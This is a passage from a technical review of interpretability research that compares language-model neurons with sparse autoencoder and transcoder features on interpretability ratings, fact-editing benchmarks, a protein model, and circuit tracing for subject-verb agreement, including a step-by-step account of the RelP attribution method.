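Neurons and SAE features did about equally well, but transcoder features were interpretable nearly twice as often as neurons (27 compared with 14). That difference is too large to be due to chance, though most of the additional interpretable features were superficial. The sample is too small to detect modest differences between the other groups, and judging units by the passages that activate them most strongly tends to make neurons look more interpretable than they are, as explained earlier.

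Of the 50 SAE features, 35 were uninterpretable, whereas features in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues had scored well. The two studies used different standards, models and SAE locations. The near-tie in Gemma reflects poor ratings for SAE features as much as good ratings for neurons.

In another task, an annotator guessed which of four sources each unit came from, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The annotator was right for 86% of the plain neurons, 28% of the top-k neurons, 18% of the transcoder features and 13% of the SAE features. The annotator could recognize plain neurons by their small and highly variable activations, so hiding a unit's origin may not make its ratings blind.

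Ye and colleagues checked whether the scores were similar because the transcoder had rediscovered the neurons. For each neuron, they found the transcoder feature whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. They then found the closest neuron for each feature in the same way. Only 527 pairs had a similarity above 0.9, or 5.7% of the 9,216 neurons and 3.2% of the 16,384 features. For 41% of neurons and 66% of features, the best match was below 0.3, and when the researchers read the passages for pairs with similarity that low, the two units almost never meant the same thing.

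Well-matched units were interpretable in 23 of 50 cases, and neurons without a match in only 9. The transcoder plausibly keeps many of the interpretable neurons and replaces many of the uninterpretable ones. But 28% of the unmatched transcoder features were conceptual too, and Ye and colleagues can't tell whether these are useful parts of polysemantic neurons or artifacts of the transcoder. Comparing the vectors that units write also ignores when each unit fires.

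### Features built from groups of neurons

If several neurons together represent a concept, a researcher can look for such groups directly, without an SAE. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collected hidden-layer activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

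$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons, and the corresponding row of $Y$ gives how strongly the feature is active on each token. The entries of $Y$ must be nonnegative, but the weights in $Z$ can be negative, which suits gated neurons. The method keeps only the largest weights in each column so that each group stays small. Multiplying a feature by the down-projection gives the vector it adds to the residual stream.

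To test concept detection, a language model described each feature based on the inputs that activated it most strongly, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's average response to the fitting sentences and its average response to the neutral ones, so it is positive when the feature responds more to the fitting sentences. More than 75% of the neuron groups had positive scores. The neuron groups did about as well as public SAEs for the MLP output, or better. They also did better than the SAEs at steering, where amplifying a feature pushes the model to write about a concept.

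Shafran and colleagues also trained SAEs on the hidden layer, which most studies don't do. The neuron groups beat these SAEs too, but the SAEs were trained on the same small dataset and had only as many features as there were groups (100 in the main results). SAEs normally have thousands of features and far more training data, so their scores here are a poor estimate of what a good hidden-layer dictionary would score.

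Features for different weekdays share a core set of neurons and differ in a few others that promote or suppress particular days. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern with "social security". This suggests that it is possible to improve on single neurons in the hidden layer, and that just adding neurons together provides some of the improvement.

### Editing facts in the residual stream

When researchers tried to edit facts, SAE features often did no better than residual-stream coordinates and sometimes did worse, even though the rotation argument implies that dictionaries should outperform these coordinates more easily than they outperform MLP neurons.

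*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) uses RAVEL to change a city's country but not its continent, and vice versa. The edits are made to the residual stream at the city's token, so the paper's "neurons" are residual coordinates. The paper compares these with four public SAEs and, as an upper bound, with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses labelled edits to learn the best directions for a given concept. The data covered 40 cities.

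Residual coordinates had an average accuracy of 71% to 73% in layers 1 and 5. The best SAE, from OpenAI, scored between 70% and 73%, the other three scored between 39% and 64%, and DAS scored 94% to 96%. The averages hide what happened to each attribute in layer 1:

| Units edited | Changing the country: country / continent correct | Changing the continent: continent / country correct |
|---|---|---|
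| Residual coordinates | 96% / 46% | 48% / 97% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% / 51% | 49% / 97% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% / 36% | 37% / 52% |
| DAS | 94% / 93% | 94% / 99% |

The coordinates may not have separated country from continent at all. To change the country, the mask replaced 89% of the coordinates. Replacing all of them would nearly always have made the country right, but the continent would have been right only when the two cities shared one. To change the continent, the mask replaced just 12%. Replacing none would also have left the country right, and the continent would again have been right only when the cities shared one. Both rows of numbers fit this explanation if a little under half of the city pairs share a continent. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern, so it seems to have tied with the coordinates because both failed to separate the two facts.

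The other SAEs did worse, probably because their reconstructions damaged the model's knowledge. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 vector with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction without editing it, the model kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities. With the OpenAI SAE, it kept 95%. Native coordinates avoid this loss because they need no reconstruction.

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), is a broader test. One of its two tracks concerns finding where a model represents a particular variable. The paper defines a neuron as one dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The vector is the residual stream at a chosen token in every task except one on GPT-2, which uses the outputs of attention heads and has no SAE results.

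Their score is how often an edited model gives the answer that a simple causal model predicts. For a multiple-choice question, for example, the variables are the position of the right answer and its letter. A learned mask again selects the units to replace. The results for Gemma 2 2B, as percentages averaged over layers, were:

| Variable | Whole vector | Residual coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | DAS |
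|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 48 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 75 |
| City's country | 49 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 57 |
| City's language | 45 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 62 |
| Science question: position | 43 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 76 |
| Science question: letter | 63 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 88 |
| Colour question: position | 44 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 77 |
| Colour question: letter | 61 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 95 |
| Carrying the one in addition | 29 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 31 |

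Editing coordinates clearly beats replacing the whole vector for most of these variables, unlike in GPT-2, so coordinates do separate the variables to some extent. SAE features score below coordinates in every row, and also for all eight variables in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference averages about 7 points over the two models. It is small for facts about cities and largest for multiple-choice questions, where an SAE trained on general text may have no feature for something like "the third option is right". At each method's best layer, SAE features and coordinates score close to each other on some variables, and SAE features are ahead by a point on a few.

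### Why coordinates with little meaning can support edits

These results are surprising if one takes them as a test of whether coordinates are meaningful. On an editing score, the dictionary does worse than the native axes in the residual stream, even though the native axes there should be little better than random directions. The most likely explanation is that the masks can use any number of units, since neither study penalized large masks.

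A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the stream represents country along a unit vector $c$ and continent along a perpendicular unit vector $k$, both pointing in random directions relative to the coordinates. If we copy only the coordinates in a set $S$ from one city to another, the fraction of each difference that we transfer is about

$$\sum_{i\in S} c_i^2 \quad\text{for country}, \qquad \sum_{i\in S} k_i^2 \quad\text{for continent}.$$

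(There are also cross terms, but they average out when there are many coordinates.) Now let $S$ contain every coordinate for which $|c_i| > |k_i|$, which is about half of them. The fraction transferred is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi \approx 0.82$ for country and 0.18 for continent. Since the model's answer is a single word, this could easily be enough to change the country without changing the continent.

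No coordinate in this example has a meaning by itself, and a random rotation would not change the two fractions. Masking works less well when each concept occupies many directions. With ten directions per concept, the best half of the coordinates transfers about 63% of one concept and 37% of the other. A mask over thousands of coordinates can still do a fair amount of useful editing with arbitrary axes. It depends on the choice of axes less than a probe limited to a few coordinates, but more than a probe that uses all of them.

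SAE features also face a disadvantage in the MIB setup. To avoid damaging the model, Mueller and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error on the original input back after each edit. When they copy features from an input about Tokyo into one about Paris, any information about Paris that the SAE failed to capture therefore remains. Editing coordinates directly can replace that information too. SAE masks may also be harder to learn, because a feature that is inactive on both inputs provides no training signal about whether to include it.

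Native axes may still be somewhat better than arbitrary ones for editing. Principal components, which are a rotation of the coordinates, score 3 to 6 points lower on the facts about cities in both models. But unlike a random rotation, they concentrate much of the variance in a few axes, so the mask selects among coarser pieces. Running the same masks on randomly rotated coordinates would settle the question and take little compute.

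DAS beats the coordinates on almost every variable, so the residual stream contains better directions, but the public SAEs don't supply them in a form that these masks can use. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions improved substantially on earlier results in a later competition on the same benchmark, so methods that go beyond directions may do better still.

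### One unit per concept in a protein model

When a single unit has to detect a concept, the comparison in the residual stream gives the opposite result. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a transformer that takes proteins as input in the form of amino acid sequences. They trained SAEs on the hidden states after each block of the smallest, six-layer version. The "neurons" in their comparison are therefore the 320 residual coordinates, and each SAE has 10,240 features.

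Biologists have labelled many proteins by hand with concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs. Simon and Zou tested each unit, either a coordinate or an SAE feature, against 433 of these concepts. They converted its activation into a yes-or-no prediction using the best of five thresholds, then computed an F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of labelled cases that are detected). A unit matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 46 coordinates per layer matched a concept, compared with up to 2,548 SAE features. The coordinates covered 15 different concepts, while the features covered 143.

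This is a large gain over residual coordinates, consistent with the rotation argument, but the headline numbers make it look larger than it is because the dictionary has 32 times as many units. Matches make up 14% of coordinates and 25% of features, so a feature is less than twice as likely to match as a coordinate. The count of distinct concepts is a better measure of what the dictionary offers, but having more candidates also raises that count.

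The scoring also suits sparse units. Many annotations cover hundreds of amino acids, while a feature may fire on only two of them, so Simon and Zou count a labelled region as found if the unit fires anywhere inside it. For one feature, this raised recall from 0.011 to 1.0. The rule makes sense biologically, but a unit that is active nearly everywhere gains less from it because its precision stays low. Simon and Zou also rescaled the coordinates so that their minimum became 0 and their maximum 1. Only high values then count as predictions, so the scoring misses a coordinate that marks a concept with strongly negative values.

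As a control for the dictionary, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of the protein model and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of their features matched any of the biological concepts, although hundreds responded to particular amino acids. The matches in the real model therefore depend on what it learned in training. An equivalent control for the coordinates would be to rotate them and count the matches again, to see whether 46 is more than random directions would give.

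## Circuit tracing with neurons and with dictionary features

Circuit tracing is the search for a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. The size of that set is another way to compare dictionary features with neurons, and this comparison has produced the best evidence so far that neurons are good units. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues argued that circuits made of neurons become intractably large because interpretable features usually combine very many neurons. Two years later, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each.

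### Finding and testing a circuit

The standard test task is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has", which requires keeping track of whether the first noun is singular or plural after a second noun appears. Let $q$ be the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its raw score for the wrong one.

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are units at particular tokens, so the same neuron on two tokens counts as two nodes, and its edges are the influences between them. To test a circuit $C$, researchers let its nodes keep their own activations and set all other units to their average over a dataset, a step called mean ablation. If $q(C)$ is the average result, $q(M)$ that of the full model and $q(\varnothing)$ the result with every unit averaged, then

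$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{q(C)-q(\varnothing)}{q(M)-q(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{q(M\setminus C)-q(\varnothing)}{q(M)-q(\varnothing)} .$$

Completeness is measured the opposite way, by setting the circuit's nodes to their average values and running everything else normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness scores are better. Suppose the full model scores 5 and the fully ablated model scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4, its faithfulness is 0.75. If the model without the circuit scores 2, the circuit's completeness is 0.25.

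Faithfulness and completeness differ when a model has backup components. If either of two neurons can do the same job alone, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful, but removing that circuit changes nothing, so its completeness is 1.

To choose the nodes, one needs to know how much each unit matters. Take a sentence $x$ and a counterfactual with the noun's number switched. If a unit has the value $v$ on the first and $v'$ on the second, its effect is the change in $q$ when we replace $v$ with $v'$ and leave the sentence alone. Measuring this directly takes one run of the model per unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has over 450,000 neurons at each token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

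$$\text{effect of } v \approx \frac{\partial q}{\partial v}\,(v'-v).$$

This estimate can be badly wrong when $q$ isn't linear in $v$. Suppose $q$ rises one for one with $v$ until $v=1$ and is flat after that, with $v=2$ and $v'=0$. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over several points between $v'$ and $v$. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the path, so the estimate is $0.5\times(-2)=-1$. This takes more computation, typically ten backward passes instead of one.

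### Why circuit size tests a basis

Rotating the axes at a location doesn't change the total of these first-order scores. If $g$ is the gradient of $q$ with respect to a vector $v$ of activations, the scores add up to

$$\sum_i g_i\,(v'_i-v_i) = g\cdot(v'-v) = (Rg)\cdot R(v'-v)$$

for any rotation $R$. The choice of axes only determines how the total is divided among units, and a circuit is small when a few units have most of it.

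In the simplest case, $g$ and $v'-v$ point in the same direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If one axis lines up with that direction, a single unit accounts for the whole score. If the axes are randomly oriented, each unit's share is the square of a roughly normal number, and it takes about 500 units to reach half of the total. Circuit size therefore depends on the orientation of the axes, which is the subject of the rotation argument.

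Circuit size does not measure interpretability, because a neuron that is decisive for verb agreement can also fire on a dozen unrelated things. A small circuit shows that the model's computation is concentrated on certain axes, which is probably necessary for those axes to be useful units but not sufficient.

### Features against the native axes of the same locations

The claim that features give much smaller circuits comes mainly from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits for four kinds of agreement sentences in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, treating SAE features as if they were part of the model. In Pythia, 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 native axes. In Gemma, the figures were 500 and about 50,000. Destroying the behaviour took a few features, but hundreds of native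 axes in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The paper calls these axes "neurons", but it defines a neuron as any direction aligned with the model's coordinates, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Its SAEs are for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and the baseline replaces their features with native axes. The comparison therefore includes no hidden-layer units and measures the gain from dictionaries at three locations that all lack a privileged basis. A factor of 15 in Pythia and 100 in Gemma is roughly what one would expect from the rotation argument. One would also expect crowdworkers to rate features as significantly more interpretable than the native axes, as they did in the paper. Marks and colleagues describe the rating result as replicating that of Bricken and colleagues, who had compared features with actual neurons.

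Marks and colleagues also help their feature circuits by allowing an SAE's reconstruction error to be a node. One error node in Gemma 2 2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers, whereas a native axis is one number, and they acknowledge that the two aren't comparable. They therefore also report circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream dictionaries severely disrupted the model and capped how faithful a circuit could be. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* likewise reports that the performance of an agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B collapsed completely without the residual stream errors.

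In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the errors of the Pythia SAEs accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, so a small part of the vector can matter a lot. The residual stream is probably more sensitive to these errors because it carries everything. If an MLP dictionary misses something, the stream still has what earlier layers wrote, but if the stream itself is reconstructed badly, no other path carries the lost information. Part of the apparent gain from dictionaries in the residual stream is thus due to error nodes, which no one claims to interpret.

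In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. The transcoder stands in for the MLPs in a "replacement model", and the researchers trace individual steps through its features. According to Arora and colleagues, the paper's neuron baseline selects neurons by how active they are. They object that the obvious control would have been to trace neurons with the same gradient method as the features.

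A baseline that picks neurons by activation alone can make them look much worse than they are, because a very active neuron may have no effect on the answer. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared two ways of selecting neurons when searching for groups that drive Llama's predictions. Groups built from the most active neurons explained 2.7% of prompts, no better than groups with shuffled members. Multiplying each activation by its gradient raised this to 9.9%.

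### Moving the baseline into the hidden layer

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs per task to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. They traced native axes in the hidden layer, the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. For the last three, they also traced features from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Like Marks and colleagues, they allowed error terms in the SAE circuits.

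With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, at similar faithfulness and completeness. This is close to a controlled experiment on privileged bases. The MLP output $m$ is a linear function of the hidden layer $h$, so if $g$ is now the gradient with respect to $m$, the first-order scores satisfy

$$\sum_j g_j\,(m'_j-m_j) = \sum_i (g\cdot w_{\text{out},i})\,(h'_i-h_i),$$

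where $w_{\text{out},i}$ is the direction that neuron $i$ writes. Both locations have the same total to divide. The hidden layer has 3.5 times as many axes to divide it among, so if neurons were arbitrary axes, their circuits should be larger.

The actual scores of neurons had a wider spread and more outliers than those of the native axes elsewhere. The top neurons were also spread fairly evenly over the model's depth, while the top MLP output coordinates were almost all in the last two layers. This suggests a second, less interesting reason for the factor of 100. If the greedy selection picks units mostly from two layers, it must select a very large number before it includes the earlier steps. Selecting a fixed number of units per layer would show how much this matters.

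### RelP, step by step

Even in the hidden layer, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients. The remaining difference disappeared with another attribution method, RelP (relevance patching), which also takes a single backward pass. It works as follows:

1. Run the model normally on the sentence and record all activations.
2. For the backward pass, treat certain quantities as constants with the values they just had. These are the divisor in each RMSNorm, the attention pattern and the factor $\sigma(z)$ in $\text{Swish}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$.
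3. Halve the gradient wherever it passes through the product in a gated MLP.
4. Multiply each unit's gradient by the difference between its values on the two sentences.

After the second step, everything except the product in the gated MLPs is linear. The third step is needed because gradient times input counts that product twice. Suppose a neuron's gate reading is 3 and its up reading is 2. Ignoring the constant factor, their product is 6. Both readings are proportional to the input, so gradient times input gives $2\times3 + 3\times2 = 12$, twice the correct total. The halving keeps a path's score from doubling each time the path goes through an MLP. It also makes the scores of a layer's inputs add up to the score of its output, the main property that integrated gradients was designed to have.

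The frozen quantities only affect how RelP ranks the units. Arora and colleagues test the resulting circuits on the original, unmodified model, so a bad approximation would show up as low faithfulness. Averaged over the four tasks, about 200 neurons ranked by RelP were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

RelP's advantage seems to be larger for small units like neurons than for whole attention heads and MLPs, which are the nodes in the circuit track of MIB. On that track, its average error on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as for attribution patching and slightly better than the 0.10 of the best version of integrated gradients. Random selection scores 0.74.

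### The gain at each location

SAE features trained on the MLP output gave slightly smaller circuits than neurons when both used integrated gradients, and neurons gave circuits 100 times smaller than the MLP output's own coordinates did. The SAE features therefore shrink the circuit by a factor of at least about 100 relative to those coordinates. With RelP, the features have no advantage over neurons.

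The corresponding gain in the hidden layer is unknown without an SAE trained there, but to match a 100-fold gain, such an SAE would have to replace 200 neurons with about two features. That seems very unlikely, since SAEs on the MLP output, which contains nearly the same information, needed about as many units as there were neurons in the circuit. The gain is therefore very likely smaller in the hidden layer than at the MLP output. However, RelP also improved the circuits made of output coordinates, so the gain at the MLP output may be well below 100-fold with that method.

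The residual stream is harder to assess because Arora and colleagues plot its results as curves without giving the gap as a number. They report that RelP improved the faithfulness of residual coordinates but not of the residual stream SAEs. The dictionary's gain there is therefore smaller than it appears with integrated gradients. Marks and colleagues also used integrated gradients, so their pooled factors of 15 and 100 may be too high for the same reason.

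Comparing raw circuit sizes between the residual stream and the MLPs is unwise for two reasons. First, a residual coordinate counts as a new node after every block, so a circuit that carries the noun's number through 32 blocks has to include at least one node in each. An MLP circuit only needs the neurons that write this information, because the residual stream then carries it forward without adding nodes. Second, the zero point of faithfulness depends on the location. Ablating all the neurons leaves attention running, so a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit explains what the MLPs contribute, whereas ablating the whole residual stream leaves nothing. Both problems affect native axes and dictionary features at a given location in roughly the same way, so the ratio between their circuit sizes is more trustworthy than either size alone.

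The results carry over to Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where neuron circuits were much smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates (by a factor of about 100 in the 2B model) and close in size to those from the Gemma Scope SAEs. Arora and colleagues also varied the dictionary size in the 2B model from 16,000 to 65,000 features, which had little effect. So a dictionary doesn't seem to do better just by offering more candidates, which was one of the confounds discussed earlier.

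They also tried a version without counterfactual sentences, since matching pairs aren't available for most behaviours of interest. The attribution methods then compare each unit's activation with zero. In this setting, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than any other basis, including SAE features.

### Search methods, error terms and easy tasks

The strongest objection to calling neurons and SAE features equal is that the result depends on the attribution method. Neurons did worse than features with integrated gradients but matched them with RelP, so another method might put features ahead again. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* offers one candidate, replacing attribution scores with a learned mask whose training favours keeping fewer features. The resulting circuits are smaller than those from integrated gradients and explain the model's behaviour better. If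 this method helped SAE circuits but not neuron circuits, features could come out well ahead. A fair test would learn masks for neurons, SAE features and residual coordinates.

Neurons, however, reproduce the MLP exactly, so their circuits have no error nodes, and a circuit with 200 neurons consists of 200 scalars. If it performs only as well as an SAE circuit that includes error vectors, the comparison still arguably favors neurons.

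Subject-verb agreement is also an easy case because it depends on a single yes-or-no variable, comes up in nearly every sentence and has one right answer. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models dedicate small groups of neurons to such computations because they are frequent enough to justify the capacity they use. A basis that works well for agreement may not work for irony or legal reasoning.

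Arora and colleagues also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which came from earlier work on cross-layer transcoders. They traced 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, then picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features in the earlier study, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

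This is good evidence that neurons can represent intermediate steps of reasoning. But people selected the 23 neurons from 257 and knew which groups to look for, so the result doesn't show much about how interpretable the other 234 are.

The agreement circuits offer less selectively chosen examples of neurons. One neuron, in layer 19, is negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they". It is positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The highest-scoring neuron at the last token is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Each sign is somewhat interpretable by itself, which supports counting a gated neuron as two features. The automatic description of the layer 19 neuron's negative side is "direct references to objects or concepts", and someone who read only that would hardly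 guess its role in verb agreement.

The number of connections also makes these circuits hard to read. When Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they still needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they recommend finding principled ways to cluster them.

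### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Several studies from 2026 follow up on this idea. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that do base-10 addition. The model uses them for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found sparse neuron computation in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, along with short descriptions that predict when its neurons fire strongly. That model is a mixture of experts, in which each token goes through only a few of many small MLPs. Arora and colleagues suggest that such designs, and perhaps gated MLPs too, make neurons sparser. If they are right, dictionaries will have less to add in the hidden layers of newer models. Residual stream coordinates are not changing in a comparable way.

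Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they recorded the five neurons per layer with the largest product of activation and gradient at the last token. They then linked neurons that appeared together much more often than chance and used a clustering algorithm to divide the network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

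A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests on some set of layers. First, removing the community must change the prediction substantially. Second, removing all MLP neurons in those layers must also change it substantially. Third, keeping only the community must leave the prediction nearly unchanged. "Always-on" neurons, which are among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, stay active in the second and third tests. The first and third tests resemble completeness and faithfulness, but they compare the whole distribution over next tokens, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

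The clearest example is a circuit of six neurons in six layers that makes the model continue with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only them and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. Three of those four are also among the 12 constantly active neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand from their circuits, so both studies identify these three as influential but uninformative.

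To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tried every subset on 100 of the prompts that the community explains:

| Community neurons kept in the six layers | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the strongest (layer 14) | 0.68 |
| The strongest and one other (layer 5) | 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except the strongest | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |

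Two of the six neurons can do nearly all that the six do together, but removing those two does only moderate damage because the other four compensate. A circuit with just these two would score very well on faithfulness and poorly on completeness. Redundancy like this also makes neurons look worse in comparisons of circuit size, since a complete circuit has to include the backup neurons. A dictionary feature can sum several neurons from one layer into a single unit, but only a cross-layer dictionary could sum neurons from six different layers.

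In total, communities explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers for 3.3%. Communities with shuffled members explained at least one layer's contribution for about 3%, so the grouping accounts for roughly seven percentage points. Among the explained prompts that Shilov and colleagues classified, the largest class was common phrases such as "each other", at 31%. Grammar accounted for 15%, and retrieval and computation for only 3%.

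Some of the other 90% of prompts may have small groups of neurons that the method did not find. It looks only at the last token, misses behaviours that are rare in its data and puts each neuron in only one group at a given clustering setting. Still, if agreement were typical of what language models do, one would expect a figure higher than 10%. No one has run the same three tests on dictionary features, so it is unknown whether they would explain more of these prompts than neurons do.

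## How far transcoder features reproduce single neurons

Neurons and dictionary features may give circuits of similar size because many of the features are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the weights of 13 public transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. Features that closely match a single neuron account for most feature activations in the later layers of about half of these transcoders. So although a dictionary can learn any directions, it often learns ones close to individual neurons, the basis that the architecture privileges. Any gain in interpretability in the hidden layer must then come from the other features or from small improvements to the copies.

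### Putting neurons into the form of features

Shabalin and Piotrowski split each gated neuron by sign, as described earlier, so that each half has approximately one reading direction, like a transcoder feature. These directions, which they call the neuron's *effective encoders*, are $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$ for the positive half and $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$ for the negative half. The matching decoders are $w_{\text{down}}$ and $-w_{\text{down}}$. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly agreed with this approximation. The study leaves out weak activations, where the approximation may not hold.

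Their top-k rule usually uses a $k$ of 32, 64 or 128 and treats each layer separately. Neuron activations in Qwen 3 grow by an order of magnitude from early to late layers, so a single cutoff for the whole model would keep mostly late neurons.

A transcoder feature counts as a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity with those of the same neuron. The usual threshold is 0.7, although some counts use 0.6. Both are far above chance, since in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream the best match among 20,480 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a separate cluster, but the best threshold for separating them varies between 0.6 and 0.9. A similarity of 0.7 is also far from an exact match, because only about half of the feature direction's squared length lies along the neuron's.

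### How common neuron features are

Neuron features usually make up a small part of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The table shows eight of the transcoders. The two middle columns describe one layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last two columns are averages over half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

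| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 42% | 52% |
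| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 25% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski summarize this share as over half of all activations in late layers, which fits the single layer better than the averages. Averaged over the second half of the layers, the share ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. Averaged over the first half, it ranges from 10% to 46%. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over 50% by the middle layers, but two of the transcoders have a larger share in the first half than in the second.

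A wide transcoder contains a copy of nearly every neuron, at least judging by decoders. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a matching decoder in a transcoder with 32,000 features and 93% in one with 256,000. Ye and colleagues found far fewer close pairs in Gemma 2 2B, but they used a threshold of 0.9 and a dictionary of only 16,384 features.

A feature and a neuron can write in the same direction and still fire on different tokens, so the encoder matters too. For pairs with very similar decoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the neuron's activation predicts when the feature fires. Their measure was AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher when the encoder similarity was above 0.7, and about 0.6 to 0.66 when the similarity was lower. Random guessing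 would give 0.5.

The copies aren't exact. In layer 22, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, even when only the top 32 neurons count as active. The feature thus keeps the neuron's direction but fires in fewer contexts. If a neuron's strongest activations are its most coherent ones, this alone could make the copy easier to explain, without any change of basis.

An earlier experiment with a two-layer story-writing model suggests that transcoder features that copy neurons can also copy their polysemanticity. A researcher distilled one of the model's MLPs into a ReLU MLP with four times as many neurons and a sparsity penalty, which amounts to a transcoder. About 29% of the new units, or roughly one for each original neuron, had decoders that closely matched an original neuron's. The researcher rated these "neuron simulators" much less monosemantic than the other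 new units, and rated the features of an SAE the most monosemantic. Most of the new MLP's accuracy came from the simulators. A high share of features that match neurons may therefore indicate that a transcoder imitates its MLP faithfully, but not that its features are easy to understand.

The simulators' encoders had an average similarity of only 0.15 with the original neurons' encoders, although the activations of the one simulator the researcher plotted had a 0.99 correlation with its neuron's. The simulators would not have met the definition of a neuron feature. In similar experiments on another story model, stronger sparsity penalties nearly eliminated the copies, so their number depends partly on how the dictionary is trained.

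### Which features recur across training runs

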